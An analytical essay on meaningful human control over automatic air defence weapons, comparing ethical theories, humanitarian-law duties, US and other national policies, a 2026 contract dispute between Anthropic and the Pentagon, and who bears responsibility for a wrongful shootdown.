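The gun does fairly well on Roff and Moyes's four elements. Its behaviour is predictable in open water, and the captain knows the surroundings and can answer for the decision, but timely intervention is a weak point. The city battery does badly on almost every element. Its classifier may be less reliable in fog, its operator knows too little about the context, and in half of the engagements there is no time to intervene.

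### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers then at Delft University of Technology, gave the phrase a theoretical basis in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this to systems made up of people and machines, and arrived at two conditions for meaningful human control.

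The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. If a change in those facts gives these people a reason not to fire, the system should not fire. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

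A ship's defensive gun can meet both conditions. The captain wants it to destroy missiles and spare everything else, and in open water a rule based on speed, height and course distinguishes missiles well. The captain also knows the gun and expects to be held responsible for what it does. Neither condition depends on the sailor at the console, so the gun could meet both with nobody watching. It would do worse in a crowded formation. In 1991, the Phalanx gun on USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of decoy material that nobody had a reason to shoot.

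The city battery fails the tracking condition even if it identifies every drone correctly. The commander has a strong reason not to bring a drone down on a school, but the battery cannot respond to that reason because it has no information about the school. Requiring an operator to approve each shot from the same radar picture would not solve this. It is also doubtful that the battery meets the tracing condition. The supplier understands the classifier, the airport's managers know the traffic and the commander knows the threat, but possibly none of them understands how the three interact.

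The tracking condition can also be used to identify a problem that counting human decisions would miss. In the earlier weapon assignment example, an officer raised one site's value from 40 to 50, and the software left another site undefended. The software applied the new value, but the resulting assignment did not reflect the officer's reasons.

A weakness of the theory is that people can disagree about which reasons are relevant. A commander may be willing to risk one airliner to stop a large raid, while the passengers are not. If the battery does what the commander wants, it tracks the commander's reasons. Whether this is enough for meaningful human control depends on a moral judgement that the theory alone does not supply.

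### Control that varies with the weapon and its use

Amoroso and Tamburrini think that no single formula for human control can suit every weapon. In *Filling the Empty Box*, they give human control three functions. It should act as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction does not lead to an attack on civilians. It should make it possible to hold someone responsible. It should also ensure that a person, as a moral agent, takes decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

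They then use five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and engages targets, but a supervisor can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation.

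The default is level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions, written as if-then rules that set the required level according to what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. In both their papers, Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest allowing level 4 for some defensive systems, and in the longer one they rule out level 5.

The gun at sea therefore passes while the sailor stays at the console, but drops to level 5 and fails if the sailor leaves, even though its targets and behaviour have not changed. The fail-safe function makes this difference hard to justify, since a sailor with five seconds to act can rarely prevent a first mistaken burst. The sailor could still prevent a second one, and could switch the gun off if a friendly helicopter approached unexpectedly. The veto is therefore worth having, but most of the safety comes from the empty sea and the narrow firing rule.

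Whether the city battery qualifies for the exception depends on how states word it. The exception covers the defence of "human-occupied sites or vehicles" in the longer paper and systems with "exclusively defensive functions" in *Filling the Empty Box*. Both wordings fit the city battery. But Amoroso and Tamburrini treat learned decision-making as a compelling reason for more human control, and they count the presence of civilians among the relevant features of the setting. Until states agreed on a rule for such batteries, the default would apply and a person would have to choose each target. With one operator, about 30 of the 60 drones would then get through.

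### Limits on target, area and duration

A third approach places control mainly in the limits people set before the weapon operates. In their joint study *Limits of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross include limits on the types of target, the place and the length of time. They do not consider such limits enough by themselves and also call for suitable human supervision. Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute to the Dutch government the stronger view that commanders can exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. They find this view too permissive for weapons that search for targets, for the same reason that they doubt boxed autonomy.

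The gun at sea is close to ideal by this standard because it engages only one narrow class of object, within about two kilometres of the ship, for one night. These limits provide nearly all the control, and they would constrain the gun equally well if the sailor were not watching.

The city battery fails as described, because a rule that covers low, slow, approaching objects also covers a landing airliner. But its owners could redraw the limits. Suppose the battery covers a radius of 20 km, an area of about 1,257 square kilometres. Two strips, one at each end of the runway and each 15 km long and 2 km wide, would together take up 60 square kilometres, about 5% of the total. The battery could require a person's approval to fire in those strips and still fire automatically in the other 95%. A drone at 50 metres per second would take five minutes to fly the length of a strip, which is ample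 time to examine one drone.

Ambulance and police helicopters could still enter the remaining area, because they fly wherever they have to, and so could an airliner that breaks off a landing and leaves the strip. Suchman identifies a more general problem in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, where she writes that military rules always require interpretation, unlike the rules in a program. A gunner with orders to shoot at anything low and slow would probably hold fire at an air ambulance, because the gunner knows what the order is for. A program applies the limit as written, so the programmer has to anticipate the ambulance.

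### Why the verdicts differ

Bode and Watts set a stricter test than any of these. They accept that limits on the weapon and its surroundings matter, but consider the interaction between person and machine decisive. The operator must understand the situation and how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, and must be able to scrutinise the system's choices and abort. Because the test applies at the point of use, a captain's careful decision hours earlier cannot make up for an operator who has no time to think.

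| Account | Gun at sea | Battery over the city | What would help most over the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes's four elements | Mostly passes, with little time to intervene | Fails | Better information and more operators |
| Tracking and tracing | Passes, even unattended | Fails | Data on flights and on the ground below |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels | Passes with a supervisor | Fails unless states agree on an exception | A person who chooses each target |
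| Limits set beforehand | Passes | Fails until someone redraws the limits | Airspace clear of other traffic |
| Bode and Watts's conditions | Fails | Fails | Time and independent information for the operator |

The accounts differ most on the gun, the case that worries people least. People can finish exercising control before the missile appears under the limits account, but not under Bode and Watts's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory does not tie control to a particular moment, so an unattended gun can count as under human control if it responds to the right facts and the captain understands it.

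All five accounts reject the city battery as described, but they lead to different repairs. Adding operators would satisfy Amoroso and Tamburrini without giving the battery any information about the school. Better data would help it meet the tracking condition, but the operator would still have too little time to satisfy Bode and Watts. Closing the airport would remove the airliners, though the city may not accept the closure for long. A government that made any one of these changes could truthfully claim to have improved human control, so it should specify which change it made.

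### Bode and Watts's argument from practice

Bode and Watts use their strict test to argue that human control has already lost much of its meaning in air defence. Their catalogue covers 11 close-in systems, 11 area defence systems and 6 systems against ballistic missiles. At least 60 states have operated one or more of them. Bode and Watts examined how upgrades changed each system and used two rough measures of the operator's remaining role: how fast the system responds in automatic mode and how many targets it can handle at once. Five of the close-in systems reportedly respond in around six seconds, and the S-400 in nine or ten. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone could deliberate about a target and abort an attack in that time.

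They describe the operator's job as minimal but "impossibly complex", largely for the reasons Hawley gives. Their main evidence is the five shootdowns. They call the resulting control meaningless in two senses. Operators cannot deliberate at the speed of the system, and "control" has come to mean less as people have handed over more tasks. They add that officials tend to blame such disasters on human error, which diverts attention from the system's design.

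Bode and Watts also argue that decades of use without debate have made this reduced human role a norm, meaning a shared idea of what is appropriate. Diplomats who negotiate a standard of human control may then start from what their own forces already do. Bode and Watts therefore want governments to disclose how they use such systems, and want the three conditions written into international law.

*Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) extends the argument to munitions that circle in search of targets and to software that advises commanders. Bode argues that states agree on the principle of human control but not on how much is enough, and that established patterns of use set the standard instead.

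### Does practice make a norm?

The catalogue is good evidence that automatic modes are widespread, but weaker evidence of how crews use them, because Bode and Watts relied on open sources, including marketing material, and could not see the rules of engagement. They acknowledge that a system may have automatic functions that its owner does not use.

Response time is also a poor measure of how much control remains. According to the account of Phalanx quoted earlier, a missile travelling at 300 metres per second is detected about 43 seconds before it reaches the point where the gun opens fire. If the system needed 20 seconds to respond, a person would have at most 23 seconds to decide. If it needed only 6, the person could have up to 37. A faster system can therefore leave more time for judgement, provided its owner gives the time saved to the person deciding. The number of simultaneous targets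 is a better measure, because one person has less attention for each target as the number rises.

The larger gap is between what states do and what they think is right, just as many drivers exceed the speed limit without believing that the limit is wrong. Evidence that a norm has changed would include officials defending the operator's reduced role when challenged, or citing it as a precedent for other weapons.

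Some evidence supports this. Even Stop Killer Robots accepted Iron Dome and Phalanx in 2020, and Defense One cited Phalanx as a precedent when it reported on General Gainey's plans for drone defence. But other evidence contradicts it. After the shootdowns of 2003, the US Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire without its permission. American officials also criticised reflexive approval at the Geneva talks in 2018. Bode and Watts's own report describes an upgrade to the French Crotale system that gave the operator a clearer view. Thales, which makes the system, says the infrared camera lets a person see whether an object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

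Bode and Watts regard the reforms that followed the accidents as tactical changes, because no state reconsidered whether more automation was desirable. This fairly describes Patriot. But if they count continued use as acceptance and reform as a minor adjustment, it is hard to see what evidence could contradict their argument. Lord Astor's assurance to Parliament can support either side, depending on what he meant by "authorise".

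The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that many governments and campaigners accept automatic fire at incoming munitions, within tight limits and with someone able to stop it. This acceptance covers a ship's defensive gun. Stop Killer Robots gave those conditions as its reasons, so its acceptance does not automatically extend to a weapon that lacks them. The argument from practice is more persuasive as a warning that governments may come to accept automatic fire from a battery defending a city than as proof that they already do.

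### The moral case for automatic defence

The gun at sea would fail Bode and Watts's test, but there is a strong moral argument that it should pass. Part of the argument is that the gun aims at an object. A common objection to autonomous weapons is that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, since nobody on the attacking side recognises the victim as a human being. That objection does not apply to a missile, and destroying one kills nobody unless something goes wrong.

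Waiting for approval to fire can lead to deaths on the ship. Suppose that waiting lowers the chance of stopping an attack from 80% to 50%, and that an attack that gets through kills 37 people, as the two missiles that hit USS Stark did. The delay then causes about 11 more deaths per attack on average. A mistaken shot at a two-seat friendly jet would kill two people. Automatic fire would therefore save lives overall unless it caused more than five such mistakes for every real attack.

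A supporter of this argument can also reply to the charge that nobody exercised judgement. The captain did so at dusk, with time to study the air picture and think about what might go wrong. The sailor has a few seconds and, for the reasons that Hawley and others give, may be tired or too trusting. A considered decision about a narrow class of events can involve more judgement than a reflex response to each one. Roff and Moyes's second premise supports this, since they would not count pressing a button without understanding as control. Requiring the sailor to press a button may therefore make the crew less safe while giving only the appearance of control.

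This argument is convincing for the gun at sea because the captain's limits are narrow, the crew share the risk, and few other people are close enough to be hurt.

Over the city, the same reasoning depends much more on when the battery is set to automatic. In the earlier example, requiring approval let through 29 attacking drones that automatic fire would have engaged. If automatic fire would have stopped them all, and each kills two people on average, automatic fire saves 58 lives per raid. Suppose there is also a 1% chance per night that the battery, when automatic, shoots down an airliner with 200 people aboard. If it is automatic only on the night of the raid, the expected loss is 2 lives. If it stays automatic for 50 nights for every raid, the expected loss is 100 lives, more than it saves. The assumed death tolls are rough, but they show why an open-ended permission can be wrong even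 if automatic fire is right during an attack.

The delay argument also depends on staffing, since a second operator would remove most of the benefit of automatic fire. A government that chooses to employ one operator cannot treat the resulting lack of time as unavoidable.

### Crewed aircraft, falling debris and defensive weapons that attack

Air defences can engage aircraft with people inside, which weakens the claim that their targets are objects. Phalanx can engage high-speed aircraft automatically, and long-range batteries are meant to shoot down crewed aircraft, although Bode and Watts quote a source that says air defences are "not used against human targets". Killing an enemy pilot may be justified, but the dignity objection then applies in full, because a program has selected a target with a person inside. Misidentification weakens the claim further, because it can kill people nobody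 meant to target, such as the passengers on Iran Air 655.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's version of the dignity principle is broader still, because it covers decisions that affect people's lives and property, whatever the weapon targets. When software assigns its last interceptors to one site and leaves another exposed, it determines who will be in danger, even though it targets only missiles. If the principle is right, a commander should at least choose the rule the software uses to make these decisions.

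Debris from downed drones harms bystanders. If the battery shoots down all 60 drones over the city and one in ten lands on an occupied building, there will be six impacts, some perhaps with a live warhead. That is still far better than 60 hits on targets the attacker chose, so debris is a reason to time each shot carefully but not to hold fire altogether.

The word "defensive" is the least reliable part of the case, because it describes how people use a weapon more than the weapon itself. Bode and Watts note that Russia's arms exporter advertises a close-in ship's gun, the AK-630M-2, for use against "open enemy manpower and firing points on the shore". This shows that the same equipment can protect a ship from missiles or attack soldiers on a beach, though not that the gun can fire at people automatically. A long-range battery near a border, such as an S-400 with its reported range of 250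 km, can likewise protect a city or shut a neighbour's aircraft out of their own airspace, depending on the commander's orders.

An exception for defence should therefore specify a use, such as firing at incoming missiles within two kilometres of the ship, rather than a model of gun. If it named the gun, permission that states granted because of missiles would also cover using that gun at the beach. This restriction would not affect the captain's decision at dusk.

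### Is the phrase too vague for designers?

The most common complaint about meaningful human control is that engineers cannot design systems to meet it. Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, writes that the idea gained support quickly even though "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". She thinks abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore how armed forces operate, and that this one is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. Amoroso and Tamburrini called the requirement little more than an empty box in 2019, even though they support it.

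The vagueness also affects other terms. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), describes fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Under that definition, nobody can tell whether an automatic gun belongs in the category the two organisations want to ban without first settling what makes control meaningful.

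Article 36 (2016), which originated the phrase, replied that it had always presented it as a way to structure debate. *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) defended the phrase as a straightforward way to steer discussion in a productive normative direction. Amoroso and Tamburrini see an advantage in its "constructive ambiguity", because states that could not agree on what "autonomous" means could still discuss what people should do. These are good reasons to use the phrase to open negotiations, but they do not help an engineer decide what to put on the operator's screen.

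Broad standards can lead to specific requirements, as the standard of safety does for bridges. Amoroso and Tamburrini derive two design requirements from meaningful human control. Operators should receive information in a form they can understand, and the system should be able to explain why it proposes an attack. They concede that the second requirement is difficult to meet for systems that use machine learning.

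Engineers could also test the tracking condition. They might take 200 simulated drone tracks that the battery should engage, copy each one, and change one fact that would make a commander hold fire, such as placing a crowded stadium below. If the battery engages all 200 originals and holds fire on 190 of the copies, it responds to that reason 95% of the time. This would give people a specific figure to debate, though they would still have to choose which reasons to test and decide whether 95% is enough.

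How much the remaining vagueness matters depends on the weapon. An engineer could start giving the city battery better flight data, a map of the ground and a clearer display before the theorists agree, because these changes are compatible with every account in the table. For the ship's gun, the accounts conflict on what to change. If the captain's limits are enough, the money should go into a firing rule that distinguishes missiles from friendly aircraft more clearly. If Bode and Watts are right, the sailor needs much earlier warning and an independent source of information, and where neither is possible, the gun should not fire by itself.

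## Legal duties, national rules and responsibility for errors

Under international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, a captain who leaves a gun on automatic already has duties towards civilians it might hit, whichever theory of control is right.

### Why defensive fire counts as an attack

Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects victims of war, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Shooting down an incoming missile is therefore an attack, and a battery's crew owe civilians the same basic duties as a bomber's crew. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but both accept its core rules on protecting civilians as customary law.

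It is less clear when an attack begins if a gun fires by itself. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an updated version of a 2025 position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) acknowledges that views differ. It considers each engagement a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. On this view, if a captain activates a gun at dusk and it destroys three missiles that night, the captain has made three attacks, all of which began at dusk.

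The ICRC argues that humans must make the legal assessments, and that with an autonomous weapon they can do so only before activating it. A captain who activates an autonomous gun at dusk and leaves it on until dawn therefore has to judge in advance every shot it might fire, whatever triggers it, and allow for foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only with strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

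On this view, prior authorisation has legal weight but isn't final. If an attack lasts from dusk until the gun fires, the duty to cancel it if circumstances change lasts for that whole period.

### An airliner on the radar

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An enemy missile is a military objective by nature, so its status will not change suddenly. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons much riskier against objects whose status depends on how people use them, such as a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to take soldiers to the front.

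An airliner is normally a civilian object, and the Protocol requires attackers to presume that it is one if they are in doubt about how it is being used. This presumption covers an air defence crew who know they are looking at an airliner but suspect that it is carrying troops. It does not help when the crew do not know that the aircraft is an airliner, as happened on USS Vincennes.

The law does not forbid every mistake. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify a target, but they decide on the information reasonably available to them. On the Vincennes, that information included a civil transponder code and a steady climb. A crew whose equipment showed neither might have fired without breaking any rule. An investigator therefore has to establish what the crew could have checked in the time they had.

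A commander can break the law by activating an automatic weapon, even before it hits anything. In the ICRC's view, activation is an indiscriminate attack if the commander should expect civilian objects in the area to trigger the weapon, or does not know what else might. This applies to an air defence battery in a city if its firing rule also covers landing airliners, but not to a gun on an empty sea.

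The ICRC would also treat a weapon as unlawful by nature if its users cannot understand, predict or explain its effects. It is especially concerned about machine learning that changes a weapon's behaviour after activation. A strict reading of this test might exclude any program that people know only through its test results, such as the trained policy in Palmas's simulation. But human crews also judge tracks by probability, so it seems more sensible to consider how high the error rate is and how well the commander knows it. At a false alarm rate of 5.6%, like that in the Kharkiv simulations, an automatic battery would fire at five or six of every 100 harmless aircraft in its zone. Near a working airport, that would probably be unlawful even if engineers could fully explain the errors.

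These rules protect civilians, but they did little for the crews of the Tornado and the F/A-18 that Patriot missiles shot down in 2003. Those crews depended on their own side's procedures for protection.

### Debris over a town

An attack is disproportionate, and therefore unlawful, if its likely civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Harm from falling wreckage is foreseeable, so it counts. Article 49 also applies the rules to attacks in any territory, which on a natural reading includes the defender's own.

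Suppose a drone will cross a town on its way to a fuel depot, where it would kill five civilian workers. Shooting at it over the town has a 90% chance of stopping it, but the wreckage would kill one person on average. The expected toll is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5, or 1.4 deaths. If the battery waits until the drone is over fields, the chance of stopping it falls to 80%, but the wreckage would harm nobody, so the expected toll is 0.2 × 5, or 1 death.

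Proportionality alone might allow either shot, because stopping an attack on a fuel depot is a substantial military advantage. The duty to take precautions favours waiting, since attackers must take all feasible steps to minimise harm to civilians. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones, so a commander could still argue that the depot is too important to accept the lower chance of stopping the attack.

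The proportionality rule is harder to apply if the drone is heading for a block of flats. The rule weighs civilian harm against military advantage, and saving one's own civilians is not obviously a military advantage. Lawyers can count destroying an enemy weapon as an advantage in itself, but the rule does not specify how to weigh that against a death from debris.

Another dispute is whether to judge each interception separately. Several states assess the advantage of an attack as a whole. If a commander assesses all the interceptions in a raid together, the large total benefit may obscure one shot that drops wreckage on a school to save an empty hangar. The ICRC accepts a combined assessment only for a finite attack whose parts belong together, such as parts all aimed at one composite objective. Interceptions during a single raid might qualify, but a month of unrelated ones would not.

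### What people can decide beforehand

The ICRC says that advance instructions alone are not sufficient precautions, because the duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues. It adds that if a weapon fires too fast for anyone to intervene, the law may require a slower method when one is feasible and would reduce civilian harm.

| Duty | What people can settle beforehand | What may need judgement at the time |
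|---|---|---|
| Attack only military objectives | A narrow firing rule and airspace without civil traffic | A track that fits the rule but looks out of place |
| Verify the target | Flight plans, tested sensors, a link to air traffic control | A diverted airliner or an unplanned ambulance flight |
| Avoid excessive civilian harm | A map of places where wreckage must not fall | A crowd that is not on the map |
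| Warn civilians, if circumstances permit | Sirens and shelters | When to sound the siren |
| Cancel or suspend the attack | A stop control and an automatic time limit | Whether to use the control |

The captain can decide on most precautions for the gun at sea at dusk. The city battery's surroundings keep changing, but its owner could allow more intervention by adding a second operator or requiring approval for each shot near the runway. If either is feasible, a government that prefers automatic fire because it is cheaper has a weak legal defence. Trophy has to act too fast for any such alternative, so its crew's main precaution is deciding when to arm it.

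These duties may be less strict in practice than on paper. The ICRC wants new rules on autonomous weapons and acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law. War on the Rocks, an American defence website, gives more importance to the decision made before deployment. It argues that talk of humans "in the loop" implies continuous oversight that even conventional weapons do not have.

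### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of the Protocol requires member states to review whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. A reviewer of an automatic battery would need to know what its sensors detect, what triggers it to fire, where its owner plans to use it and how often it makes mistakes.

A review of this kind suits a gun whose firing rule stays the same for 20 years, but it is harder to apply to a classifier that engineers retrain after each attack, as Volkov and colleagues did in simulation. The ICRC thinks a state must review the weapon again if machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets. Taken literally, that could mean a new review after every round of retraining, which would remove much of the speed that makes retraining useful.

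Reviewing only large changes has a different weakness, which is that small changes can add up. Suppose a classifier mistakes 1% of light aircraft for drones, and each update raises that rate by a tenth. The rate is 1.1% after the first update and 2.6% after the tenth, but a reviewer who compares each version with the one before will never see a large change. It would be safer to compare every version with the last one that lawyers reviewed, using the same set of test tracks, and to require a new review if its error rate falls outside an agreed range.

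Factors other than the error rate should also trigger a review. In the earlier assignment example, lowering an interceptor's estimated chance of a kill from 0.7 to 0.6 left a second site undefended, although the software identified every track as before. A review of a system that also assigns weapons would therefore have to test its weapon assignments as well as its track identifications. Moving a system should also trigger a review, because a classifier that is lawful over open water may be unlawful beside an airport, even if the classifier itself is unchanged.

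### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot.

In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, claimed that Pentagon policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. He was "simply wrong", according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not prohibit any type of them.

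The word "appropriate" is vague, but the directive also sets more specific requirements. Displays must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The need for this was clear in 2003, when an order to bring launchers to "ready" unintentionally fired a Patriot missile. The system must also give clear feedback on its status, which the Gettysburg's crew lacked when their identification equipment failed. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgement, although Hawley's criticism of Patriot shows that certification can mean little if the training consists of drills.

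Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this in cases of urgent military need. Many active defences do not need it at all. A system is exempt if it meets all of these conditions:

- Operators can supervise it.
- It selects and engages materiel (equipment) rather than people.
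- It provides local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks.
- It protects an installation with personnel, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard.

A separate exemption covers supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel. The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense directive covered only manned sites and platforms. The 2023 edition also allows networked defence, in which the weapon may be some distance from the site it protects. One analyst told the trade publication Breaking Defense that the changes made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

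The exemption's limit on targeting people doesn't clearly rule out firing automatically at a crewed bomber, which is equipment with people inside. The older edition excluded "selecting humans as targets", while the current one refers to "materiel targets" and leaves the definition to another Pentagon document.

"Operator-supervised" is also open to interpretation. The definition requires a design that lets operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it does not require anyone to be at the console. A sailor with five seconds might stop the ship's gun before a second burst. Trophy's crew could not stop a single shot in time, so on a strict reading Trophy would qualify only if the test applies to a series of engagements.

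An American system defending an air base against a drone swarm would fit the exemption well. A battery defending a whole city might not, because a city is not obviously an "installation". The orbital interceptors planned for Golden Dome would be even harder to describe as local defence. Systems like these probably most need senior review.

Exempt systems still go through testing and legal review, and officials must document why the exemption applies. The exemption depends on the intended use, so commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon in another way. A modified version of a non-exempt weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from what the officials approved. Testers must also check that changes made in service have not weakened critical safety features. The rules are sensible, but "substantially" leaves room for the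 gradual drift described above.

In June 2026, GlobalSpec, a commercial catalogue of standards, still listed the January 2023 edition of the directive as the latest. This is weak evidence that no newer edition exists, because catalogues can lag behind. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use". Such a clause does not repeal the directive, but it makes limits on use depend more on the government's own rules.

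### Britain, Israel, China and France

Other governments' published positions are less detailed and differ in how much automatic defence they allow. Britain's 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* opposes weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", which can be real-time supervision or limits set beforehand. A Phalanx firing automatically is easier to reconcile with this wording than with Lord Astor's 2014 assurance that a human authorises every weapon release.

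Israel has argued at the Geneva talks that people exercise judgement throughout a weapon's life, including when they design and test it. On that view, the engineers who wrote Iron Dome's software and the officers who drew its map of protected areas contribute to human control. This fairly describes how people authorise a weapon's actions in advance, but it leaves open how much judgement a crew must still exercise during an attack.

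China's 2018 paper for the talks defined lethal autonomous weapons so narrowly that almost no air defence would qualify. Its criteria included being impossible to stop once started, which excludes any gun with an off switch, and being able to learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. In 2021, France's defence ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partially autonomous ones that work within limits set by commanders.

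All four positions could allow the gun at sea, but they would probably differ over the city battery. A working off switch would be enough to put the battery outside the Chinese definition, while British policy would require officials to decide whether five minutes of overloaded supervision is appropriate above an airport. None of these texts sets a minimum time for a veto or a maximum number of targets per operator.

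### The Anthropic dispute

A 2026 contract dispute raised the question of whether a software supplier may set its own limits on military use. Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, had supplied the Pentagon since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked it to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

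Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He wrote that the proposed limits were based on knowledge of "how these particular models behave" and that he was not questioning the Department's military expertise. He also offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would hold a veto over the Department. He gave the company three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, which lets the Department exclude it from contracts.

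The court's account of the negotiations contains no mention of missile defence and no definition of lethal autonomous warfare, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's limit would have covered a system that fires only at missiles. A Phalanx in automatic mode is autonomous, but one could argue that it is not lethal, because its intended target is an object.

The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, later told CNBC, on 20 November, that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A ban on battle management could cover software that ranks threats and assigns interceptors. But the court describes Anthropic's final position as much narrower, and its account is better evidence than a television interview because it is based on emails and sworn statements.

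Courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It noted that the limits on Claude's use were purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the Department used Claude. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

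On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The majority accepted as reasonable the Department of War's concern that lives could be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The law in that case did not require malicious intent. The evidence included a public health agency's problem with refused requests, which, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes, Anthropic later resolved. The majority attributed the designation to the company's refusal of a contract term rather than to its advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

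The Department has since stopped using Anthropic's products, a spokesperson told MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026) thought the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

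The Department feared that a model might refuse an instruction, and Anthropic feared that one might make a grave mistake. An air defence battery with 30 seconds to act cannot risk either, so each concern is a good reason not to put a general-purpose language model between the radar and the launcher.

The Department and Anthropic disagree about who should decide this. The Department can argue that an elected government answers for national defence, and that a company does not know enough about an operation to judge it. Anthropic can argue that a supplier knows its model's weaknesses best, and that "lawful" is a weak limit when American policy bans no type of autonomous weapon. The California court accepted that the Department may choose another supplier, so the litigation is about the penalties for Anthropic's refusal and will not settle whether automatic defence is lawful.

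### Who answers for a wrongful shootdown

Critics often claim that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's mistakes. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of this argument in 2007. He argued that if a machine can learn and choose for itself, its programmers cannot control what it does and its commander cannot predict it. He also argued that the machine itself cannot meaningfully be punished. This leaves a responsibility gap, and Sparrow thought it wrong to use weapons in war that create one.

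Suppose the city battery shoots down an airliner while on automatic. Several people made decisions that contributed.

| Who | What they decided | When they would be at fault | What makes it hard to hold them responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to stop the shot | They had a warning and enough time | They may have had neither |
| Commander | The mode, place and hours | They left it on automatic while airliners were landing | They may have relied on other people's tests |
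| Configurer | The firing rule and its limits | They wrote a rule that covered airliners | They may have left the post years earlier |
| Developer | The classifier and display | They ignored faults that proper tests would reveal | Military suppliers often have legal protection |
| State | To buy, approve and deploy the battery | Its forces broke international law | Another state may have to bring the claim |

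The commander is a better candidate for blame than the operator, who is the easiest person to blame but often the least able to have prevented the loss. If the ICRC is right that the attack begins when the weapon is activated, the commander launched it and had to consider the airliners at that point. Not understanding the classifier is a poor excuse, because choosing to activate a weapon one does not understand can itself be the fault. This is the best reply to Sparrow's argument, at least when commanders know that their understanding of the system is limited.

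The reply is weaker if the commander had good reason to trust the system. Suppose thorough tests found no errors near airports, but an unusual malfunction then caused one. Perhaps nobody was to blame, as in some aircraft accidents with human crews. The lack of a culprit is not always a gap in responsibility, but it is one if the commander relied on the developer's tests, the developer relied on the commander to keep airliners away, and neither checked with the other.

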